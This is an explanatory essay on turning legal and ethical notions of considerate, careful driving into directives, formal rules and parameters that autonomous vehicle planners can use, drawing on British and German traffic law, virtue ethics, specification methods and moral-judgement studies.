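# Turning considerate and safe driving into rules an autonomous vehicle can follow

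## What driving law means by "considerate" and "safe", and what a machine needs instead

An autonomous vehicle (AV) performs the whole driving task without a person controlling or monitoring it. In British law the usual terms are "automated" and "self-driving". Designers have to give an AV some account of good driving, and traffic law supplies only part of it. The law sets exact requirements such as speed limits, but it also requires drivers to take care, show consideration for others and keep to a speed that suits the conditions. A human driver works out what these less exact requirements mean on a particular street. An AV's software compares possible movements using conditions and numbers, so someone has to work out in advance what the requirements mean, or find a way for the software to learn it from examples.

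A common situation shows how much there is to work out. A driver in a British town turns into a residential street where cars parked on the left leave room for only one vehicle at a time, and a van is coming the other way. A considerate driver slows well before the first parked car and stops far enough back for the van to come through without a tight swerve. Stopping early also shows the van's driver that the way is clear. If the van has already stopped to wait, the considerate driver should probably go, since otherwise both vehicles would be left waiting. If the parked cars are on the van's side instead, the driver has priority but may still hold back, for instance because the van is already halfway through.

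Written law covers some of this. Under section 6 of Germany's road traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), a driver who wants to pass an obstruction or a stopped vehicle must let oncoming vehicles through first. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), or Vienna Convention, commits its member states to similar rules. Drivers meeting oncoming traffic must leave "sufficient lateral space", and must slow down or stop if something blocks their side. The older *Convention on Road Traffic* (1949) already had "sufficient space". In Great Britain, Rule 163 of *The Highway Code*, the official guide for road users, advises drivers to give way before passing parked vehicles "on your side of the road" (in the chapter *Using the road (159 to 203)*). So it is clear who should give way when only one side is blocked, but none of these texts specifies how early to slow, where to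 wait or how much space is sufficient, and Rule 163 gives neither driver priority when cars line both sides. On these points, drivers have only the general duties of care and consideration.

### How the law words care and consideration

Section 3 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, headed *Careless, and inconsiderate, driving*, makes it an offence to drive "without due care and attention, or without reasonable consideration for other persons" using the road. Section 3ZA explains these two standards in different ways.

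Driving is careless "if (and only if)" it "falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver". This test compares the driving with that of an imagined person. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance describes dangerous driving as driving that falls far below the same standard, where the danger would be obvious to a competent and careful driver. When Parliament wanted a different standard for police drivers with special training, it again listed no specific movements in the Act and made the comparison with a competent and careful constable who has the same training. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the same approach, using a careful and competent human driver as the minimum standard for AVs.

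Under the Act, a driver lacks reasonable consideration for other people "only if those persons are inconvenienced by his driving". Inconvenience is necessary but not sufficient. Charging through the narrow stretch of an empty street is not inconsiderate in this sense, whatever the driver's state of mind. A driver who makes the van wait three seconds has perhaps inconvenienced its driver, but a court could still find the driving reasonable. The inconvenience test is fairly promising for a machine, because software can estimate whether another vehicle had to brake or stop. Braking could then serve as a proxy for inconvenience, which nobody can measure directly, but there is no such obvious proxy for whether the driving was reasonable.

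Section 1 of Germany's StVO begins with a general duty of "ständige Vorsicht und gegenseitige Rücksicht", which the City of Bonn translates as constant caution and mutual consideration. The wording is the same in the StVO as amended in January 2026. Under the section's second paragraph, drivers may not harm or endanger anyone, and may obstruct or annoy people only as far as the circumstances make it unavoidable. Whether an obstruction was avoidable depends on what else the driver could have done, so judging it means comparing possible movements, as an AV's software does.

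Rule 147 of the Highway Code begins "Be considerate". Most of what follows concerns the driver's temper: be patient, try to understand other people's mistakes, and pull over to calm down if someone's bad driving has upset you. An AV has no temper, so the main advice left for it is the last item, to hold back when another road user pulls out in front, let them get clear and not follow too closely. An engineer could start from that item because it describes how to move in a particular kind of situation.

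### "Must" and "should"

The Code distinguishes two kinds of rule by their wording. A rule with MUST or MUST NOT, in capitals, restates a legal requirement that it is an offence to break, and cites the legislation. A rule with "should", "should not", "do" or "do not" is advisory. Under section 38(7) of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, failing to observe the Code does not in itself make anyone liable to prosecution, but any party to a civil or criminal case may rely on the failure "as tending to establish or negative any liability".

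So an advisory rule can matter after an accident. In a 2009 Court of Appeal case (judgment published by The National Archives), counsel for the appellant used section 38(7) against three men who had stayed near their car on a flyover after a spillage. He argued that the Code advises people in that position to move somewhere safer, so the men were partly to blame for what happened to them. Similarly, a driver who ignores Rule 163 and squeezes past the parked cars doesn't commit an offence just by ignoring the rule. But if there is a collision, the van driver's lawyer can cite the breach, and a prosecutor can use it as evidence that the driving fell below the standard of a competent and careful driver.

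Rule 195, on zebra crossings, suggests the problem with programming the MUST rules first and treating the others as refinements. Drivers *must* give way to a pedestrian who has moved onto the crossing and *should* give way to one who is waiting to cross. An AV that followed only the first requirement would drive past everyone standing at the kerb. The second requirement is also harder to compute, because it depends on whether a person near the crossing means to use it, while the first depends only on where the person is.

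Legally binding rules can also be less precise than advisory ones. Under Rule 144, drivers MUST NOT drive "without reasonable consideration for other road users", which is a very vague requirement. Under Rule 163, they "should" leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking cyclists at up to 30 mph.

### Rules and standards

Legal theorists describe this difference in precision as one between rules and standards. A rule attaches a legal result to facts that anyone can check, while a standard names a principle that someone must apply to the circumstances. A speed limit of 30 mph is a rule, because a car travelling at 35 breaks it whatever the weather or the driver's skill. A duty to drive at a speed that is safe for the conditions is a standard. Article 13 of the Vienna Convention imposes such a duty, requiring drivers to take account of the lie of the land, the state of the road, the load, the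 weather and the density of traffic. It gives no weights for these factors, so two sensible drivers can choose different speeds.

Road law generally uses rules and standards together. Under Rule 124 of the Code, drivers must not exceed the speed limit. Rule 125 describes the limit as an "absolute maximum" that may be unsafe in the conditions, and under Rule 146 drivers should not treat it as a target. An AV that always drove at the limit when the road ahead was clear would follow the rule but fail to meet the standard on many streets.

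A rule is easy to program but will be wrong in some cases its drafters did not foresee. A standard avoids that error by leaving the decision open. With human drivers, a court often makes the final decision afterwards, based on evidence about one event. An AV has to decide beforehand, many times a second, in situations nobody has listed.

Legislators sometimes go part of the way themselves. Section 3 of the StVO starts from a standard, that speed must suit the conditions, and then narrows it. Drivers must be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be in danger, they must be able to stop within half of it, presumably because a driver coming the other way needs the other half. In symbols, for a speed *v*, a reaction time *t*, a braking deceleration *a* and a visible distance *s*:

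*v·t* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *s*/2

A computer can check this, although the StVO gives no values for *t* and *a*. For overtaking, section 5 requires a "sufficient" gap to the side, with a minimum of 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere when a motor vehicle passes pedestrians or cyclists. It sets no minimum for passing another car. The British figure of 1.5 metres is newer than the rest of its rule. The Code's amendment log, *Updates*, dates the guidance on safe overtaking distances to January 2022.

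However, a detailed rule can still contain a standard. Under Article 12 of the Vienna Convention, when two vehicles meet on a steep mountain road, the downhill driver pulls in unless a lay-by lies conveniently ahead of the uphill vehicle. If one has to reverse, the downhill driver does so unless reversing is "manifestly" easier for the uphill driver, which somebody still has to judge.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission met the same difficulty when they considered a "digital highway code" in their review of driving law for AVs. Out-Law News reported that they concluded in a 2018 consultation paper that a digital map of road rules would not be enough. Developers would also need rules for handling exceptions, which are "currently implicit in 'common sense' driver behaviour, personal value judgements and prosecutorial discretion". They asked, among other things, when an AV might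 mount the pavement or edge through a group of pedestrians.

### How an AV chooses a movement

Going through the choice step by step shows where a standard would have to enter the software. Designs differ, and some developers train a single neural network to do several steps together, but the usual steps are as follows.

1. The AV senses its surroundings. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) supply data from which the software estimates the position and speed of everything nearby. The estimates are uncertain, so the designers must set how sure the software has to be that a stationary car is parked and will not pull out.

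2. It predicts what the others will do. The van may keep coming, slow down or stop. Here the designers need a condition for when the van counts as giving way. British drivers often flash their headlights to mean "come through", yet under the Code's Rule 111 nobody should assume that a flash means this. Section 11 of the StVO lets a driver rely on someone else's giving up priority only if the two have reached an understanding.

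3. It generates candidate trajectories. A trajectory is a path together with the time at which the vehicle reaches each point on it, so driving through now and driving through after the van are two trajectories even if the path is identical. If the candidates do not include an early, gentle stop, no later step can choose one.

4. It scores them. The software throws out trajectories that break a fixed condition, such as touching a parked car, and gives each of the others a cost.

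5. It picks the trajectory with the lowest cost, follows it for a fraction of a second and starts again with fresh data. If two options are nearly equal, the AV can switch back and forth between them, creeping forward and stopping in a way the van's driver cannot read. Designers therefore need another number, for how much better a new option must be before the AV changes its mind.

The part of the software that does the last three steps is the planner. In a simple version, the cost of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum:

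*J*(τ) = *w*₁*c*₁(τ) + *w*₂*c*₂(τ) + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ(τ)

Each *c* measures something undesirable about the trajectory, such as the AV's own delay, harsh braking or the delay it causes to the van, and each weight *w* sets how much that measure counts. The planner can include "considerate" in this sum only after somebody has chosen a quantity to represent it, such as the van's delay in seconds, and decided how many seconds of the passengers' time one second of the van's is worth.

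### Four levels of translation

Getting from the statute to these numbers takes several decisions, and four terms help keep them apart. An abstract norm names a quality of driving without specifying which movements satisfy it. A directive recommends an action for a type of situation. A formal rule expresses the directive in logic or mathematics, so a computer can check whether a stretch of driving satisfies it. A parameter is a number that the formal rule needs but the directive doesn't specify.

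| Level | Meeting a van in a narrow street | Overtaking a cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract norm | Drive with reasonable consideration for others | Drive with due care and attention |
| Directive | Leave room for oncoming traffic | Give cyclists plenty of room |
| Formal rule | The AV enters the narrow stretch only if it will leave it at least *T* seconds before the van arrives | While the AV is alongside the cyclist, the gap between them is at least *d* |
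| Parameter | A value for *T* | *d* = 1.5 metres at up to 30 mph |

Each step down the table makes the demand easier to check, but may also change what it requires. The Vienna Convention's definition of giving way, for example, is already close to a formal rule. A driver who must give way may not continue if this might compel other drivers to change direction or speed "abruptly". An engineer could replace "abruptly" with a deceleration limit that a planner can test. But an AV built to that definition could enter the narrow stretch whenever the van still had time to slow gently, and the van would end up waiting every time. If the engineer lowered the limit until the van hardly had to slow, the AV might sit behind the parked cars for minutes on a busy street and inconvenience the drivers queuing behind it.

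## When a specific directive can stand in for a virtue of driving

Degani, a researcher at General Motors in Israel, thinks designers can't skip all these steps by simply telling an AV to be considerate. Degani worked on ISO 39003, an international standard on the ethical behaviour of AVs, and explained its purpose in a post for the Institution of Engineering and Technology. People can tell each other "do what you think is virtuous to do", Degani argues, but they have to tell a robot exactly what they want. Consideration is a virtue, meaning a settled good trait of character, and a directive such as "leave room for oncoming traffic" is at best a proxy for it. How good a proxy it is depends on how often following the directive differs from being considerate, and on what happens when it does.

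### Why a robot needs precise instructions

Before people can instruct a robot precisely, they have to decide what they consider good conduct, which each driver now does alone. Degani gives the example of a busy roundabout, where the law requires drivers to wait for a gap. At 8:30 in the morning there may be no gap for an hour and a half, and the drivers behind are honking. Human drivers eventually edge in without a written rule for when that becomes acceptable, but an AV's designers have to write one.

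Degani, borrowing loosely from Kant, asks how one would write the rules of driving if one could dictate them to everybody. One answer is that a vehicle should stay in its lane unless it has to move over to reach its destination or has some other pressing reason. If traffic is moving at 60 mph, a vehicle has good enough reason to pull out around a truck doing 15 mph but not one doing 55.

A manufacturer can install the same software in every car, so it makes sense to consider a directive's effect on everybody at once. The World Economic Forum (2018) pointed out that small changes in driving behaviour would add up to a large difference if all cars drove themselves. A flawed directive is repeated across a fleet, so it can affect far more people than one inconsiderate driver. Degani gives the example of an AV waiting at a red light with a lorry about to hit it from behind. If the junction is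 empty, a human driver might roll forward to soften the impact, but an AV with an unconditional rule to stop at red would stay where it is. Degani calls such robots "dumb and dutiful" but considers their dutifulness an advantage, because an AV won't bend a rule for its own benefit as people do.

Developers can now train a vehicle on examples of good driving without writing any directives, which weakens Degani's claim somewhat. But Glavaničová and Pascucci (2021) point out in *Correctness and Completeness of Programming Instructions for Traffic Circulation* that people also design the learning procedure, so what the machine learns still depends on human decisions. And a developer who has trained a car to be considerate still has to check that it is, which takes some description of considerate driving.

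### Carrying "considerate" down to a requirement

Medical ethicists faced a similar problem earlier. Principles such as "respect the patient's autonomy" are widely accepted but settle few cases. Richardson (1990), in *Specifying norms as a way to resolve concrete ethical problems*, proposed making the norm itself more specific by adding clauses about who should do what, when, where, how or to whom, instead of deducing answers from principles or weighing principles against each other by intuition. The added clauses must be relevant to the original norm, and whatever satisfies the narrower norm must also satisfy the original one, once any "generally speaking" has been removed from both. Paulo (2016), in *Specifying Specification*, treats the method as a way to keep a stable connection between the foundations of an ethical theory and its use in particular cases.

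For the narrow street, "be considerate to other drivers" becomes "when parked cars leave one lane and a vehicle is coming the other way, be considerate by leaving it room to pass". The new clauses specify when to be considerate, to whom and how. The new directive may not meet Richardson's condition, which requires that nobody could leave room and still be inconsiderate.

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel set out a version for engineers in 2013. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) restates it as a hierarchy with values at the top, norms for a particular context below them, and design requirements at the bottom. Before specifying a value, a designer has to conceptualise it, or clarify what it means. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app needs an interface where users can choose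 what to share and later change their minds.

"Considerate" has competing conceptions too. British law ties inconsiderate driving to inconveniencing people, which suggests that a considerate car causes as little delay and braking as it can. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) defined a considerate driver for its participants as one who changes behaviour for other drivers' benefit, which would require the car to give something up. A third conception is doing what others on the road expect, so that they can plan around it. For the van in the narrow street, the first might favour going ahead of it if there is time, the second waiting even when the AV has priority, and the third following local custom. Choosing between them partly means deciding what is good or bad for people. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) makes this point as a criticism of medical ethics, arguing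 that adding content to a principle always involves an appeal to human goods and evils. A designer has to decide, for instance, whether a three-second wait is a harm and whether frightening someone is worse.

Taking the second conception, the chain might run as follows:

- Value: consideration for other road users.
- Norm: where only one vehicle fits, let the oncoming driver through without making that driver stop or swerve.
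- Design requirement: detect the narrow stretch early enough to slow gently, and wait far enough back for a van to pull in.

Designers can also use van de Poel's hierarchy from the bottom up, by asking what purpose each requirement serves. The waiting position leaves the van a path back to its own side, so it serves no purpose when the oncoming vehicle is a bicycle that fits through anyway. Engineers who kept the requirement without its purpose would have no way of noticing this.

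In practice, people often stop before they reach specific directives. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) sorts experts' expectations of AVs by level, from moral principles through strategy and tactics to operation. Under social legitimacy, the experts wanted courteous, non-threatening driving at the tactical level but mentioned nothing at the operational level.

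### Recording the chain in an assurance case

In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander offer a way to document the whole translation so that outsiders can inspect it. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, which set out claims about a system, the evidence for each, and an argument that the evidence is enough. Menon and Alexander adapt four principles from a British defence standard: developers should define the ethical requirements, preserve their intent when breaking them down into smaller ones, satisfy them, and deal with any behaviour that emerges later and conflicts with them. The resulting template has five main claims, which the right-hand column below applies to the narrow street.

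| Claim | What the developers have to show | For "leave room for oncoming traffic" |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | They followed professional codes of conduct throughout | Records of who chose the directive and who reviewed it |
| B1 | They specified the vehicle's ethics adequately, in line with local law and norms | The directive agrees with Rule 163 and with what drivers there expect |
| C1 | The intent survives translation into design and risk decisions | A traceable link from the directive to the waiting position and sensor range |
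| D1 | The vehicle satisfies the requirements | Tests in which vans get through without braking |
| E1 | They have looked for emergent conflicts and reduced them as far as reasonably practicable | A plan for the case where other drivers learn that the AV always yields, and stop giving way to it |

For claim C1, Menon and Alexander use "risk profiles", which state whose risk, or what kind of risk, the developers reduce first. Developers given the directive "avoid harming children", for example, might prioritise risks to children and then choose components that are better at telling children from adults. The method fits consideration less well than safety. Menon and Alexander count a traffic jam that delays an ambulance as an indirect harm, but a van driver who has to wait ten seconds has suffered no harm of the usual kind, so a developer would have to include inconvenience in the case separately.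 They left testing the template on a working vehicle to future work.

The template lets a reviewer see where a chain went wrong. For example, a test report might show that the car always leaves 15 metres even if no one has argued that 15 metres is considerate, and claim B1 would expose that omission. The template can't supply the missing argument, though, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could complete it.

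### The case that virtue has no code

John McDowell's essay *Virtue and Reason* (1979) contains the best-known argument against reducing virtue to rules. McDowell argues that a kind person's reliable sensitivity to what situations require is a form of knowledge. That doesn't mean the person could write it down. However carefully someone drew up a code, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike that same person as wrong. McDowell draws on Wittgenstein's discussion of rules to argue that this isn't a defect of reasoning. Even when people continue a simple number series, they go on in the same way because they share a practice, and no formula could fix every later step without relying on that shared understanding.

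Driving provides some support. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* gave participants the example of a car waiting to turn left across traffic on an American road. An oncoming driver can be considerate by slowing down to give the car time to turn, or by speeding up to get out of its way. Whether either is considerate depends on the speeds, the distances and the traffic behind. Someone who looked only at the accelerator trace would find nothing in common among the considerate cases.

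The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out a reply on behalf of moral principles. The argument is that good judges work out whether an action is right from its ordinary features, so they must have at least an implicit grasp of regularities that connect those features to the verdict. In the left-turn case, the regularity might be to choose whichever movement gets the waiting driver across soonest without danger. This is a much better directive than "slow down", but it has its own exceptions, such as when it would mean speeding up past a school. A regularity that drivers grasp implicitly could also be too long for anyone to write out. So the reply probably supports learning considerate driving from examples more than writing it as a list.

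Furlan, who examines the same dispute in bioethics, treats uncodifiability as a challenge to specification in particular. If McDowell is right, adding clauses to a norm never makes it complete. Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms*, defends principles but accepts that using them skilfully takes judgement, which depends on character and moral insight. With an AV, that judgement has to come from the people who write and revise the directives, and they have to exercise it before the van appears.

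In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart made the narrower point that general words have "open texture", meaning that they apply clearly to some things and doubtfully to others. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it is less clear that it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Similarly, "oncoming traffic" clearly includes a van, but less clearly a mobility scooter on the carriageway or a rider leading a second horse. A person can think about such a case when it comes up, whereas an AV's software puts the object in some category regardless, possibly one that nobody chose with this directive in mind.

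Hart traced the difficulty to two limits on rule-makers. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't settled exactly what they are aiming at. The second limit seems more serious for driving. Until a bin lorry stops every 20 metres along the narrow street, whoever wrote "leave room for oncoming traffic" may never have considered whether the rule was meant to spare the other driver a wait or to keep two vehicles from meeting nose to nose. If it was meant to spare the other driver a wait, the AV should probably go between stops.

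Open texture makes a rule uncertain only in borderline cases, and most encounters with vans are clear ones. McDowell's argument applies to clear cases too, since an action could clearly count as leaving room and still be a mistake.

Rosalind Hursthouse, in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), answers a related complaint, that virtue ethics can't tell anyone what to do. She argues that every virtue yields an instruction (do what is honest) and every vice a prohibition (do not do what is mean). Hursthouse calls these "v-rules", and doesn't claim that a clever person without moral insight could apply them. The positive rule "do what is considerate" is therefore little help to an AV, and it merely repeats Rule 147 of the Highway Code.

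The prohibitions are more useful, because drivers have many words for each other's vices, and many of those words describe movements. Tailgating is following too closely, so a designer needs to specify little more than a minimum distance. Queue-jumping and cutting in are harder to define, but they can still be recognised from where and when the cars move. A designer could address bullying without having to identify a motive, by forbidding the movements drivers usually bully with, such as accelerating towards an oncoming car so that it has to back up. A list of such prohibitions won't make a car considerate, but it would rule out much of what people complain about.

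### Two tests and four cases

Glavaničová and Pascucci provide a more exact way to compare a directive with the norm behind it. Their definitions use a set of norms *N*, the set of circumstances *C* to which the norms apply, and a set of instructions *I* for a machine that is working properly. The instructions are *correct* if complying with them never leads the machine to violate *N* in any circumstance in *C*. They are *complete* if they enable the machine to comply with *N* in every circumstance in *C*. A proxy is therefore correct if following it never produces inconsiderate driving, and complete if it never misses considerate driving that the situation calls for. Correctness closely resembles Richardson's condition that whatever satisfies the narrower norm must satisfy the original.

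A correct instruction can be stricter than the norm. In Glavaničová and Pascucci's example, the speed limit on a road is 120 km/h. One car has instructions to stay below 100 km/h, and another has instructions to stay below 80 km/h. Neither car can break the limit, but the second has fewer options.

Here are four cases for "leave room for oncoming traffic", all on a street where parked cars leave a single lane.

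| | Considerate | Not considerate |
|---|---|---|
| **Room left** | The AV slows early and waits short of the parked cars. The van comes through at a steady speed. | The AV drives up fast and brakes at the last moment. There is plenty of room, but the van's driver has already braked hard, expecting a collision. |
| **Room not left** | The AV is most of the way along the parked cars when the van turns in from a side road. It carries on and clears the lane in two seconds, while the van waits. | The AV enters just ahead of the van and stops nose to nose with it, and the van has to reverse. |

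The directive gives the right answer in the top left and bottom right cells, which are probably the most common cases. The late-braking AV shows that the directive is not correct, because the car complied and was still inconsiderate. If the AV that carries on could just as considerately have pulled into a space between the parked cars, then a directive that made it do so would only be strict, like the 80 km/h limit. If it could only have left room by reversing past a cyclist, the directive rules out the considerate movement and requires an inconsiderate one, so it fails both tests.

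Both failures are fairly easy to fix. "Before entering a narrow stretch, slow early enough that an oncoming driver need not brake, and leave room" deals with all four cases. McDowell would expect a fifth, and an AV could easily produce one by slowing early and leaving room but stopping across the entrance to an ambulance station. Another clause would fix that. A designer cares less about whether this process ever ends than about whether the remaining cases become rare and mild. The philosophical argument rules out a perfect code, but it doesn't show whether that will happen. A directive that failed once in ten thousand encounters, and caused only a short delay when it did, might still do better than many human drivers.

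Glavaničová and Pascucci think completeness across all circumstances may be impossible because traffic varies so much. They suggest starting with a small set of circumstances *C*, such as one category of vehicle on one category of street, and adding others once the instructions work well enough. An AV that a manufacturer confines to certain roads and weather already has a smaller *C* than a human driver.

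Yielding more does not always make a car seem more considerate. In the lane-merging experiment, participants generally rated an AV as considerate less often the more selfish its settings were, but they found the car that served only the human driver's interests and gave its own no weight the least considerate of all. The researchers attributed this to people needing to see a driver as rational before they see it as considerate. A car that gives up its own progress entirely may also be hard to interpret. However, *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) reports that a car given the general aim of not making things worse for other drivers left more space when merging. This is modest evidence that leaving room is a reasonable proxy for consideration in ordinary cases.

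The two tests also affect who is to blame for a bad directive. Glavaničová and Pascucci would give software developers only norms that already fit particular circumstances. A developer could then be liable for coding "leave room" wrongly, but not for cases where leaving room falls short of being considerate. Somebody else would have to take responsibility for those cases, and the law's general duty of consideration doesn't specify who.

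### Consideration without motives

Even if a directive passed both tests on every street the AV used, it would be odd to call the car considerate, since it doesn't care whether the van's driver gets home. Aristotle distinguished doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, which requires that the person knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a stable character. An AV arguably has the stability, because it behaves the same way at the end of a long day, but it doesn't choose anything for its own sake, at least not in a sense Aristotle would have recognised. Wapniarski (2025), in *Aristotelian Virtue Ethics as an Impasse-Resolver for the Discussion Surrounding Autonomous Vehicles*, notes that researchers have questioned whether AI systems can meet all of Aristotle's requirements.

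For many purposes this hardly matters. The British test of inconsiderate driving does not require ill will. Menon and Alexander likewise separate behaviour from the reasons for it. A developer might program a steady driving style only to protect the company's reputation, and the style could be acceptable even if the motive wasn't. They want both the behaviour and the reasons recorded, so that people who share the road with the car can judge each.

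Motives do matter in situations the directive doesn't cover. When the usual solution fails, a driver who cares about the other person has a reason to keep looking for another, such as waving, reversing a little, or getting out to fold in a parked car's mirror. An AV that has only the directive "leave room" has no further aim unless its designers supplied one. This is the practical side of McDowell's argument, and a reason to keep the higher levels of van de Poel's hierarchy somewhere in the system.

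### What people judge when they judge driving

Researchers can measure how much a driver's character affects onlookers' moral judgements. The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model divides a moral judgement into evaluations of the person, the act and the outcome. *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (Dubljevic, 2020) proposes the model as a basis for programming AVs, partly because it explains why good intentions and a good result can lead people to judge a bad act less harshly.

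Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, tested the model on everyday driving. They asked 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy to each read two short stories and rate the moral acceptability of what the driver did from 1 to 10. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is driving a child to school and meets a yellow light. The parent stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash. In the other, a son who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet and obeys or ignores a stop sign. Each story had eight variants, which combined two versions each of the driver, the action and the outcome.

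All three factors affected the ratings, and the deed had the largest effect across both stories. But the factors explained only about 8% of the variation in ratings for the pet story, against 49% for the intersection story, so Pflanzer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the pet story. Character then had the largest effect, by a small margin. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 457 professional ethicists, who read the stories or watched them as video clips, and 146 students, who watched simulations on a 360-degree screen. The table gives effect sizes as ω², the share of variation that a factor accounts for, and Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For ω², 0.06 counts as medium and 0.14 as large.

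| Sample | Measure | Driver's character | Keeping the rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers, both stories (Pflanzer and colleagues) | ω² | 0.051 | 0.098 | 0.038 |
| Philosophers, intersection story only | ω² | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Ethicists (Cecchini and colleagues) | *d* | 1.21 | 0.07, not significant | 0.53 |
| Students, acceptability to society | *d* | 1.16 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The overall result for ethicists combines opposite effects in the two formats. Those who watched the clips rated drivers who kept the rule 1.66 points higher, while those who read the text rated them 1.37 points lower. Cecchini and colleagues had no compelling explanation, though they suggest that readers may have regarded rolling past a stop sign as a mere breach of convention. *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, NC State's press release on the first study, claims that the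 findings generalise because philosophers of every school agreed. They did agree in that study, and the follow-up found no significant differences between schools overall, but the reversal between formats complicates the claim.

The philosophers' ratings are the most relevant figures for a directive that covers only what a driver does. On average, they rated a bad driver who kept the rule 4.67 and a good driver who broke it 4.59, so good character made up for the violation almost exactly. Keeping the rule raised a good driver's rating by 3.2 points and a bad driver's by only 1.8. On this evidence, an AV with perfect directives might get less credit for its driving than a person whom onlookers considered kind.

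The inference to AVs is shaky, however. Every driver in these stories was human and clearly good or bad. Nobody rated a driver with no character at all, so we can't tell from these studies where an AV would fall on the scale. The character cues were also extreme. Readers can be told that a parent is abusive, but the van's driver knows nothing about whoever is coming the other way except how the car moves.

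People on a real street therefore have to infer character from conduct. Cecchini and colleagues suggest building proxies for good character into an AV's acceleration, braking and courtesy at junctions. These proxies are also deeds, but more specific ones than "leave room". In the table of four cases, two of the AVs leave the van the same amount of room, but one would look like a bully because it brakes so late. A directive that specifies only the room would miss this difference, but one that also covers how the AV approaches could capture some of what people mean by a considerate driver. It would not capture what onlookers believe about the company that wrote the software, which they may well treat as the agent.

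## How regulators and the public break good driving into behaviours

The British government is partway through writing down how it expects AVs to drive. It has published much of its reasoning, so readers can trace how it is translating the statute into driving behaviours, almost as far as the test drive.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make authorised AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads of Great Britain safer than they would be without AVs. The Secretary of State will use the statement first to help decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and then each year to assess how the whole fleet is performing. The Department for Transport published the first full draft in June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated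 Vehicles* (2026).

### A standard above the average driver

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered three possible safety standards for AVs: as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer overall than the average human driver. Everyone who replied wanted AVs to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, and the commissions left the choice to ministers. When the government later proposed the first option, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

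A careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, but nobody has established how much better. The Act would allow a higher standard, but the Department for Transport chose "equivalent" to a careful and competent driver for the draft, partly because a draft United Nations regulation uses the same standard and partly because there is no agreed definition of anything higher. The department had asked what a driver above this standard would do, and many of the behaviours people listed also came up for the careful and competent driver. Perhaps they were thinking of the same driving done more reliably, which a list of behaviours doesn't capture well.

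Some critics object to the phrase "competent and careful driver" itself. In *Self-driving vehicles*, which discusses an earlier consultation, Geffen argued for the charity Cycling UK that prosecutors, judges and juries have very different ideas of what to expect of such a driver. If so, the government has borrowed a standard that people already apply inconsistently to human drivers, so the detail it adds matters a great deal.

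### Five themes and ten principles

The department took that detail mainly from respondents to a 2025 call for evidence and members of the public at workshops. Both groups described good driving by listing things that drivers do. Officials sorted these into five themes and wrote at least one principle for each. They added other principles about fairness between groups of road users and about matters specific to AVs. The paper doesn't assign every principle to a theme, so the grouping below is approximate.

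| Theme | Draft principle: self-driving vehicles should… | Examples from the explanatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. follow traffic laws and the Highway Code | Speed limits, signs, roadworks, diversions |
| Vehicle control | 2. maintain control at all times | Smooth and stable driving, even in unexpected events |
| Hazards | 3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively | Timely action that suits the context |
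| Road conditions | 4. adapt to road and weather conditions | Safe margins |
| Interaction with others | 5. behave predictably; 7. interact safely with all road users; 8. interact safely with emergency services | Clear signals, being considerate, responding to officials' instructions |
| Added by the department | 6. improve road safety for all; 9. drive themselves only within their design limits; 10. take account of the territory | No disproportionate rise in risk for any group; comparison with sober, attentive British drivers |

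All ten use "should", like the advisory rules of the Highway Code, but the Secretary of State must have particular regard to them before letting a vehicle onto the road.

For the van in the narrow street, principle 1 brings in Rule 163, so the AV should give way if the parked cars are on its own side. Principle 3 covers noticing the van in time, and principle 5 covers making the AV's intention clear to the van's driver. None of these principles specifies how early to slow or where to wait. The Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation (CIHT) raised almost exactly this situation in its response to the consultation, and pointed out that there is little evidence on whether AVs will simply take priority wherever signs give it to them. Human drivers tend to watch the other vehicle's position and progress to judge what its driver is likely to do.

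The vague word "considerate" appears again in principle 7. According to the explanatory text, interacting safely includes "being considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people" who are more at risk. Principle 1 also includes the word indirectly, through Rule 147 of the Code. "Considerate" is no easier to program than "careful and competent", the phrase the principles started from. The van's driver is not on the list in principle 7. The list is not exhaustive, but it links consideration to physical risk, whereas the offence of inconsiderate driving can protect anyone whom the driving inconveniences.

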